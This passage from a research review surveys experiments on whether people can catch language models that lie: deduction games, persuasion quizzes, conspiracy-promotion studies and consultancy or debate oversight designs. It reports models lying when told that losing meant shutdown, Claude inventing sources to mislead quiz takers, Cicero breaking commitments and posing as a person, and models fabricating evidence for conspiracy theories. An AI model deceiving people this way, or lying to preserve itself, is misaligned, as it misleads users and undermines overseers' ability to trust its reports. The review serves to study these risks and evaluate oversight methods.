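The other is that both prompts tell the chatbot that its survival depends on persuading the detective to shut off its rival. This gives the innocent chatbot a motive to mislead too, and the study includes no check that it always told the truth. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) found that such a threat can make some models lie. They had models secretly choose an object from a short list, then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that answered "no" in every copy had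 denied its own choice. None of the three models did this in the ordinary game, but when told that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B did it in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. The result for GPT-4o is mildly reassuring, since GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer and had an explicit instruction never to lie. Still, if some innocent chatbots did lie, a player who noticed would have been marked wrong.

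### Other games against a lying model

Very few other experiments report how often people catch a lying model. The nearest to RogueAI is a virtual-reality interrogation in which the player questions a suspect, voiced by GPT-4 Turbo, about a stolen case of beer. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 18 people, mainly to find out how realistic the characters seemed. When the suspect was guilty, six of nine players said so, two thought it innocent and one was unsure. When it was innocent, four of nine said so, four thought it guilty and one was unsure.

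The players therefore judged six of the nine guilty suspects and four of the nine innocent ones to be guilty, a difference that would often arise by chance in groups this small. They were also much more willing to suspect the speaker than judges are in most experiments with human liars. The police setting or the suspect's personality could explain this. The developers made the suspect nervous and socially awkward whether or not it had taken the beer, so an innocent suspect behaved much like the popular idea of a liar.

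Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) report a higher score, 73.1%, in *PRISON*. They gave 100 crowd workers 20 lines that models had written while playing criminals in film-like scenarios. However, the workers were deciding whether a line showed a particular trait from a list that included false statements, framing someone else and faking an emotion. They had definitions of the traits and a description of the scene, and the correct answers came from GPT-4o, which was also given the character's private thoughts. Someone could recognize manipulation in these scenes without being able to tell a lie from a truth. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the workers flagged innocent lines.

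Studies of social deduction games usually report wins and losses rather than how often players detect lies. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves eliminate someone, and each day all the players discuss who the werewolves are and vote one player out. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Werewolf and tested it against 14 people who had each played more than a thousand games. Human villagers lost seven out of ten games when the model played all the werewolves. When the sides were reversed, the model's villagers lost five out of ten. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance. Villagers can also win without detecting a lie, because one of them, the seer, has a special power to check another player's identity.

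In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) placed one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in each of 21 games of Mafia with 64 people in all. In either role, it won about as often as the human players did. When asked afterwards which player was the model, people were right 59.6% of the time, compared with about 15% for guessing. They were fairly good at recognizing the model, but this doesn't show whether they knew when it was lying. The most talkative player in a round was the most likely to be voted out, which hints that players were suspicious of talkative players. If RogueAI's players shared that suspicion, it would have made them more likely to suspect the innocent chatbot, which wrote slightly more.

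Other games lack either a lying model or a human verdict on whether the model is lying. The 44 people in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) played Avalon, a similar game, with models that were always on the good side. Bargaining studies such as *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) have models on both sides of the deal. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), people interrogated a suspect played by a model, but the researchers did not rely on the players to report when the model made up details, because players who don't know the underlying story can't reliably tell.

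The board game Diplomacy provides the most data on suspicion. Players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games between people and Cicero, a Meta system that negotiates in English. Players marked each message they received as true or a lie. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have been the more reliable partner. By an automatic count, it broke a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% for people's messages to one another. The count is rough, because only about half of the broken promises it flags are real.

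The extra suspicion may have had little to do with what Cicero wrote. Players knew in advance that a machine was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. It also won 20 of the 24 games, and Diplomacy players have good reason to distrust whoever is winning. Some of the suspicion was no doubt deserved. *AI Deception* (2023) documents earlier games in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and let a player believe it was a person with a girlfriend. Nobody labelled its messages in the 24 games as lies or truths, so we don't know how often its lies were caught.

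People in the same chat did label their own lies, so human liars can serve as a comparison. They sent 45 deliberate lies to other people, who caught five (11%) and also marked about 7% of the remaining messages as lies. This gives a d′ of about 0.25, but with only five lies caught, the true value could be well above that or close to zero.

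## Models that argue for true and for false answers

The players in these games were looking for a liar. In a persuasion experiment, people only have to decide which answer is right while a model argues for one of them. The evidence about lie detection comes from comparing how well the model persuades them when it argues for true and for false answers. If people can sense that the model is lying, its arguments for false answers should persuade them less.

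### An early comparison with GPT-3

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. Each of the 1,192 participants saw 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Roughly half of the participants also saw a short explanation of each verdict, written by GPT-3 and chosen by the researchers from several drafts.

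*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the 589 people who rated headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning that they hadn't committed to it before collecting the data.

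A bigger problem is that the honest explanations had less room to change people's ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point when an honest explanation supports it, but can move down by three when a deceptive one attacks it. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being any more convincing. Some of the material was also wrong. The paper marks as true a sample trivia item stating that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation, which gives that color, is correct.

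People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons would not support the verdict even if they were true. Belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations (p = 0.02), though there was no clear effect on true headlines. However, a sincere model can also give invalid arguments, so an invalid argument does not show that a model is lying.

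### A quiz with an honest or a lying adviser

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had some people answer alone to provide a baseline. Of their 1,242 participants, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

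Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee.

A third of the questions were trivia. Another third paired a real answer with an invented one, such as which civilization had no writing, the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh". For both kinds, Claude's prompt contained the correct answer and permission to lie, so arguing for the wrong answer meant lying. The remaining questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. For these, Claude had only a recent trend and not the answer, so it could mislead people only about which outcome it thought likely.

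Claude made up details to support false answers. When a quiz taker was unsure whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, it claimed that the ship was the *Endeavour* and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". It told another quiz taker that Martin Luther's first name was Luther and, when asked which documents showed this, described the registry of a monastery in Erfurt.

The table shows how often quiz takers were right, including those in a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3. The last three columns are calculated from the group averages.

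| Persuader | Right alone | Right with honest persuader | Right with lying persuader | Average if honest half the time | Push toward truth (log-odds) | Push toward falsehood (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 0.51 | 0.80 |

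People did roughly as well with an adviser that was honest half the time as they did alone, as would be expected if they couldn't tell when to listen. Accuracy with Claude averaged 68.8% (82.4% when it argued for the true answer and 55.1% when it argued for a false one), compared with 70.2% for people who had no adviser. On these figures, Claude would have to be honest about 55% of the time, and DeepSeek about 68%, before consulting it improved accuracy, assuming that people's trust stayed the same.

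People also became more confident in their answers without becoming more accurate. Average confidence was 78.9% among those who talked to Claude and 66.5% among those who worked alone.

### How much of the resistance is prior knowledge

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was honest and 45.7% of the time when it was deceptive. This gap is weak evidence that they resisted its lies, because about 70% of people would have chosen the right answer anyway. Claude had to change those people's minds only when it argued for a wrong answer.

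Odds make the two effects easier to compare. People working alone gave 2.36 right answers for every wrong one. An honest Claude raised this to 4.68, almost exactly double, and a deceptive Claude lowered it to 1.23, or slightly more than half. The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithms of these odds, and the pushes are the differences between them:

push toward truth = ln(4.68) − ln(2.36) ≈ 0.69

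push toward falsehood = ln(2.36) − ln(1.23) ≈ 0.65

Arguments for true answers and arguments for false answers shifted people's views by almost the same amount. If people had recognized the lies and discounted them, the false arguments should have had a clearly smaller effect, so prior knowledge may explain most of people's resistance to them.

The close match is partly luck, because the result depends on which questions were asked. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone. An honest Claude then raised accuracy by 15.3 points and a deceptive one lowered it by 10.9, which favors the truth. Without the forecasts, the gain was about 14 points and the loss about 19, which favors falsehood. DeepSeek, which answered questions on finance and conspiracy theories in place of the forecasts, also pushed people harder toward falsehood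 than toward truth. The figures are averages over people and questions that vary widely. They show no consistent advantage for the truth, but they can't rule out a modest one.

Prior knowledge does not fully protect people either. Quiz takers accepted Claude's wrong answer 45.7% of the time across all 54 questions and 50.2% of the time when the 12 easiest were excluded. If every question came up equally often, they accepted the wrong answer on those 12 about 30% of the time, although fewer than 10% of people chose it when working alone. The same calculation for human persuaders gives about 17%.

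### Did the quiz takers catch on?

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which is the best evidence that people detected something. Agreement with its false arguments fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. Agreement with its true arguments fell by 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

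Quiz takers may mostly have become warier of everything Claude told them, rather than of lies in particular. Agreement fell by more percentage points for false arguments than for true ones, but agreement with true arguments was already close to its maximum, where the same fall in percentage points is a larger fall in odds. Converted roughly to log-odds, the declines are 0.06 per question for false arguments and 0.04 for true ones.

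Liu and colleagues also compared how often quiz takers agreed with the model before and after they seemed to catch it in a falsehood. They counted a catch when someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer although the model had argued for the wrong one. Agreement, counting arguments for both right and wrong answers, fell from 72.6% to 60.5% for Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek. Agreement with human persuaders hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

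Some of the drop for the models may arise because people who know more answers catch a model more often and also need it less. That would apply to human persuaders too, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and their measure can count a catch even if the person never thought about the model's motives.

If the effect is real, it comes from the quiz takers' own knowledge rather than from how Claude wrote. They learned the correct answers only after the quiz, so they could catch Claude only on questions they could already answer. They then trusted it less on the others. It is sensible to distrust an unreliable adviser, but doing so doesn't help people decide which of its remaining answers are false.

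Recognizing the AI didn't protect them either. Of the people who talked to Claude, 91% identified it as an AI. About half of those who talked to a human also thought their partner was an AI, and they were about as persuaded as those who thought their partner was human.

Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why Claude persuaded people more often than human persuaders did. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while humans wrote about 14. It also used more maximizers, the linguistic term for words that express total confidence, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Persuaders who used more maximizers won more agreement. In the statistical analysis, these words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage of nearly eight points. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging didn't predict agreement.

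This is only a correlation, and DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude while persuading people less. The analysis also compares models with people, so it doesn't show whether a model's lies read differently from its truths. A model's total confidence may help explain why people go along with it, but it doesn't help them catch lies if the model sounds equally sure of its true answers.

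### Questions people can't answer

Asking questions that people can't answer tests the role of prior knowledge more directly. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In their first experiment, people working alone were right 49% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, acting as an adviser, then discussed five of the questions with each person, and the fifth conversation was the main test. The adviser always disagreed with the person's original answer, which was wrong about half the time, so it argued for the truth in about half of these conversations.

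In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the person had been very unsure about. GPT-4.5 was no more persuasive when it argued for the true answer than when it argued for a false one. In the first experiment, it persuaded people in 82% of conversations when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance.

A later experiment used GPT-5 and questions on which people had felt sure of their answers. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for true answers and 63% when it argued for false ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Human persuaders had a larger gap, 65% against 33%. False answers may therefore be a smaller handicap for a model than for a person, but the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant.

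Combining 677 conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones. Almost all of this advantage came from people who had been both confident and correct. The estimated advantage for true answers was about one percentage point when people were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People who were confident but wrong gave way nearly as often as those who were unsure. This fits the idea that people resist a false argument when they know enough to see what is wrong with it. If they were instead noticing that lies read differently from truths, we would expect unsure readers to resist the lies too.

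Sticking to answers they already knew may not fully explain why people accepted true answers more often than false ones. In some conditions, people saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer, with no argument. If they were merely sticking to what they knew, they should have followed fewer false hints than true ones, but they followed 32% of false hints and 25% of true ones. In the matching conversations, where the adviser argued for its answer, they accepted 48% of false answers and 81% of true ones. Arguing for a false answer may therefore give readers something to test against what they know.

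That comparison is less clean than the others because it includes conversations in which people had already formed an impression of the adviser. GPT-4.5 also sometimes stopped defending a false answer. Across the experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. They conceded most often, 54% of the time, when they had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five. The correct answer is day nine.

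The experiments are also less encouraging about learning than the quiz. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. Even so, in the third experiment, which ended with a question people had already answered correctly and confidently, that adviser persuaded 21% of them to switch to the wrong answer, compared with 67% for an adviser that had been right until then. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. It persuaded 48% of people, compared with 38% for the adviser that had been right, and the difference could be chance.

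The two sets of results are compatible if people learn about an adviser mainly through questions they can already answer. Liu's quiz had many of these, since people working alone were right 70% of the time. Jones and colleagues chose the questions before the final test so that each person had already been confidently wrong about half of them. Someone who is confidently wrong will see an honest correction as an error and a lie as confirmation, so they learn the wrong lesson about the adviser.

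Even people who realized that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was lying or mistaken. After the first experiment, participants rated two explanations for its incorrect statements on a seven-point scale. For the adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, they gave honest error an average of 5.7 and an instruction to mislead, which was the correct explanation, an average of 5.9.

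The human persuaders had answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side, so the effect of sincerity can be tested separately from that of truth. Believing in their case gave them no overall advantage. They won 50% of final conversations when they argued for the answer they had originally chosen and 48% when they argued against it.

### Conspiracy theories people half believe

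*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then chatted with a model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

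Most of the prompts allowed the model to make up evidence. The table shows the average change in belief in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true statements | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
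| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When it was free to lie, GPT-4o moved people about as far toward the theory as away from it. The three newer models had larger effects, and two of them moved people further toward the theory than away from it. People who don't already know the answer therefore seem to have little protection against arguments for a false one. This agrees with the results for unsure participants in Jones's experiments.

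In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference that the averages don't show. Some people may have recognized a decisive argument. The scale could also explain part of the difference. Average belief began at 55, so a fall of 40 points ends at 15, while a rise of 40 points ends at 95, close to complete certainty.

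People had a better impression of the model when it argued for the false side. In the first study, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also found the promoting version more informative and collaborative, and rated the two versions about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people who had talked to the promoting version (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale).

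Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoter seemed collaborative because it supported a belief that participants already found partly credible, while the other version had to challenge participants. The promoter's evidence may also have seemed more novel because much of it was invented. Participants' good opinion of the model did not indicate that it was telling the truth.

Correction reversed the false beliefs, at least immediately. After the first study, the researchers told people that the model might have used false information, and a new chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about corrections, but people received one because the researchers knew which model had lied. A user who suspects nothing has little reason to ask for a correction.

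People were more cautious about what they would publish. In the fourth study, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. When models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points for each model, and neither increase was statistically significant.

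This could mean that people still had some doubts about what the model had told them, but it's at least as likely that they were concerned for their reputation, which can make people hesitate to repeat a claim in public even when they don't suspect a lie. Arguments against the theory reduced sharing even among people whose private belief hadn't fallen.

### Telling the model to stick to the truth

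In the third study, the researchers changed only the instructions to the standard version of GPT-4o, telling it to persuade people using accurate and truthful arguments. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of its checkable claims supporting a conspiracy theory. This also helps to show that many of the earlier falsehoods were lies, because the model could evidently tell them from facts when its instructions required it.

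The instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 and had little effect on arguments against the theories. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all. In many of these, it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Invented evidence had therefore made it more persuasive, and readers had failed to discount that evidence.

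GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved similarly without the instruction. In the fourth study, it had permission to make up evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four models had their developers' normal safeguards.

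Requiring a model to make only true statements doesn't completely solve the problem, because it can still mislead by omission. Across the first three studies, most of GPT-4o's claims in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A reader who checked each claim in those conversations would have found few errors.

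## Questioning a single expert model that may be arguing for the wrong answer

Quiz takers could resist a model's false arguments partly because they already knew many of the answers. In experiments called consultancy, people have much less knowledge of their own to rely on. A judge gets a question with two possible answers and talks to one expert, the consultant, which argues for one of them. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In the original version, only the consultant has the text that settles the question, but the judge can ask about it before choosing.

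*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design with questions about science-fiction stories. The judge, who hadn't read the story, saw a question and two answers and gave a probability for each. The consultant then wrote a short case for its assigned answer. The case could include quotes from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge replied with questions or objections, updated the probabilities, and then either asked for another round or stopped, which made the latest probabilities final.

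This is close to a pure test of whether people can tell when an expert is misleading them. The judge knows that the consultant is as likely to be wrong as right, so always siding with it, or always against it, will be right half the time. Prior knowledge hardly helps with obscure stories. When the same judges heard debates about them, their starting estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Accuracy much above half must therefore come from the conversation, though that includes genuine passages from the story as well as the consultant's own prose.

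### Early results, with checked quotations

In Michael and colleagues' study, the consultant was either a person or GPT-4. The 19 human participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both consultants and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 74% of 96 sessions with a human consultant and in 80% of 76 sessions with GPT-4.

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives a consultant away, but judges who catch no lie still can't be sure that the consultant is honest. With so few sessions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. GPT-4 was also a weak advocate for either side, and 26% of the material it quoted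 was repetition, compared with 2% for human consultants.

Judges were often too sure of themselves. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average was −1.24 with human consultants and −1.16 with GPT-4, so judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at once without consulting anyone, which scores −1. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of the shortfall, but confident mistakes also lose many points. A judge who is 95% sure loses 0.07 points if right and 4.3 if wrong.

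In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with similar stories, in which every consultant was a model. The main consultant, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Software marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story.

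The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. After five weeks of practice, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test. About half followed a consultancy and half followed a debate between two models. Judges were right 78% of the time after a consultancy. Without an adviser, people were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from 480 judgments on 24 other questions, so the gain of 18 points is approximate.

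In some consultancies the judge asked the questions, and in others the judge only read a transcript in which a model had asked them. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Similarly, players in the two-suspect game gained little from asking more questions.

These results, for models from 2023, show that people could often reach the right answer with help from an unreliable expert. They are weaker evidence that people could tell when the expert was lying, because the judges had genuine quotations to reason from. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the practice period, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

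### Selective evidence

The judges' mistakes show how a consultant can mislead people even if every quotation is genuine. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They blamed rhetoric and style for only 8%. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of the consultancy mistakes in their study. In another 14%, the judge had trusted the consultant without any plausible evidence.

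Questioning may not expose the chatbot that praises a kettle without mentioning the missing cut-off. If the customer, who can't see the product sheet, asks whether it contains anything worrying, the chatbot can quote a harmless line about the insulated lid. An honest chatbot describing a safe kettle might give the same reply, because it would have nothing worrying to quote.

If a dishonest consultant nearly always hides the evidence against its answer, the judge will see no such evidence about as often as with an honest consultant, so its absence is a poor cue. Careful questioning can still help, and Michael and colleagues describe sessions in which it drew out the decisive passage. But the judge has to guess what is missing, which gets harder as the source gets longer.

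More persuasive consultants also made judges less accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, although this result comes from judges that were themselves models. The researchers had the consultant write several versions of each argument, picked the most persuasive one, and varied the number of versions. As that number rose, consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for true answers, so the extra selection mostly improved arguments for false ones.

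GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged them, so the selection may have exploited its particular weaknesses, which human judges may not share. In a smaller test with people, two weaker models were less persuasive consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend but doesn't establish it.

Another of their tests separated the consultant's quotations from its arguments. Model judges did best when the consultant could only quote, and worse when it could argue but not quote. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers. If the same is true of people, a human judge would do better to read only the quotations.

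### Results without checked quotations

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with claims about COVID-19 instead of obscure stories. The 68 judges assessed, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines were ineffective. The consultant, GPT-4o, could cite sources, but the judges couldn't open them.

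Across 448 sessions, judges' accuracy was 61.4% before the consultancy and 60.0% after it. Their beliefs changed a lot, even though their average accuracy barely changed. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often judges agreed with the consultant.

| | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed before the conversation | 62% | 39% |
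| Judge agreed after the conversation | 84% | 63% |

After the conversation, judges' agreement with the consultant rose by 22 points when it was right and by 23 points when it was wrong. If disagreeing with the consultant counts as a verdict that it is wrong, judges had a d′ of 0.58 before the conversation, when they disagreed with 61% of wrong consultants and 38% of right ones. That score can only reflect what they already knew. Afterwards they disagreed with 37% of wrong consultants and 16% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.67. The conversation therefore barely improved their ability to tell right consultants from wrong ones, but it made them much more trusting, as their overall rate of disagreement fell from half of all sessions to 27%.

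Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among judges with mainstream views (227 sessions) and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics (221 sessions). After adjusting for differences such as politics and experience with chatbots, Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' final accuracy, so this contrast doesn't support strong conclusions.

It's also less clear here that the consultant was lying. The researchers gave GPT-4o accurate sources that supported the true version of each claim and misleading ones that supported the false version. It could have repeated some of the misinformation in good faith, in which case there was no insincerity for the judges to notice.

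The most recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is also the least encouraging. It used Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4-Turbo. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Each of the 80 judges took part in one three-round consultancy, with no checked quotations.

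Judges' accuracy was 51.25% before the consultancy and 48.75% after it. Of the 80 judges, 34 changed their answer, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. This is roughly what would happen if people often followed an adviser that was right half the time and couldn't tell when it was right. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence had also risen among quiz takers who talked to a persuasive model.

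With only 80 judges, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to 60%, so the result doesn't rule out a slight ability to detect the wrong answers. Carro and colleagues don't report telling the judges that the consultant would be wrong half the time, and some may have taken it for an ordinary helpful assistant. They wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. At least one general claim they count as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable. Mistakes in the answer key would pull everyone's score toward 50%. Carro and colleagues also don't report whether Opus 4.5 knew the right answers, though it probably knew most of them.

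### Why 78% and 49% can both be right

The difference between Khan and colleagues' 78% and Carro and colleagues' 49% is too large to be chance, but the two experiments tested different things. The most important difference between them is probably that Khan and colleagues' experiment verified quotations. A consultant could choose which passages to show but couldn't pass off an invented passage as verified. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.5 could make up whatever its case needed, and the judge had no way to find out. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a model could invent an alternative story in which its answer is correct.

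Carro and colleagues also made such stories more coherent by telling the consultant to argue from a general false claim, such as that nobody has managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft, and never to concede. This removed two possible signs of lying, a model contradicting itself or abandoning its case, as GPT-4.5 sometimes did when it had to defend a false answer.

The judges also differed. Khan and colleagues used 21 trained judges who had seen many consultancies and knew what a dishonest consultant tends to do, while Carro and colleagues used online participants who each saw only one. Prior beliefs may also have played a part. Few people have opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, but they may have a vague idea of whether supersonic airliners existed, and if that idea is wrong, a consultant can build on it.

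Stronger models can't fully explain why the results differ. GPT-4o was not much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo, yet Rahman and colleagues' judges, who had passed several rounds of screening, gained nothing from consulting it. They differed from Khan's judges mainly in having strong prior beliefs, less practice and no checked quotations. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time with human judges, so we don't know how much each matters. For someone reading a chatbot's answer without opening its sources, the recent experiments are the better guide.

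### Adding an opponent

Most of these experiments were meant to test debate, with consultancy as the comparison. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The idea is that an opponent can expose a lie, which should be easier than telling one convincingly.

Debate usually gave better results than consultancy. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 63.2% in consultancies to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions. However, the researchers picked 51 of the original 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned well in the consultancies. That selection may account for some of the advantage, as may the extra practice the judges had had by then.

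In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four did the reverse. The improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy started unusually low and ended at a level not clearly better than guessing. Another 232 people read debates as the first stage of experiments on group discussion. Counting everyone before any discussion, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a smaller gain but a more dependable estimate.

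The simplest explanation is that an opponent supplies the facts a dishonest consultant leaves out. In a sample debate about supersonic flight, one copy of Opus 4.5 argued that the United States couldn't have banned something that didn't functionally exist. The other pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who could question only the first copy would have had to think of Concorde without help.

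Judges' mistakes in debates fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues attribute 67% of them to poor use of evidence by the model arguing for the right answer, and Michael and colleagues found the same fault in 46% of the mistakes in debates between people. If judges relied mainly on signs of insincerity in the liar's prose, the honest side's poor choice of quotations should have mattered less.

A pair of speakers is easier to judge than a single speaker, so the higher accuracy in debates also doesn't show that people became better at judging either one. A judge who is right 78% of the time about single speakers, and leans toward neither answer, has a d′ of about 1.54. The formula for pairs gives an expected accuracy of 86% when the same judge hears both sides, close to the 88% that Khan and colleagues observed. The table repeats this calculation for the other experiments. For Rahman and colleagues,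 it uses the d′ of 0.67 from their consultancies. The number of judgments is in brackets.

| Experiment | After consultancy | Expected in debate at the same d′ | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 74% (96) | 82% | 84% (154) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% (76) | 88% | 78% (87) |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% (about half of 953) | 86% | 88% (about half of 953) |
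| Rahman and colleagues | 60% (448) | 68% | 70% (448) |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% (80) | 48% | 58% (92) |

In three of the five rows, debate helped about as much as expected if judges were no better at assessing each speaker than in consultancy. The formula assumes that the judge forms an independent impression of each side, which is only roughly true when the speakers answer each other, so the close agreement is partly luck. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the gain is larger than expected, but the consultancy figure is too uncertain to draw much from the difference.

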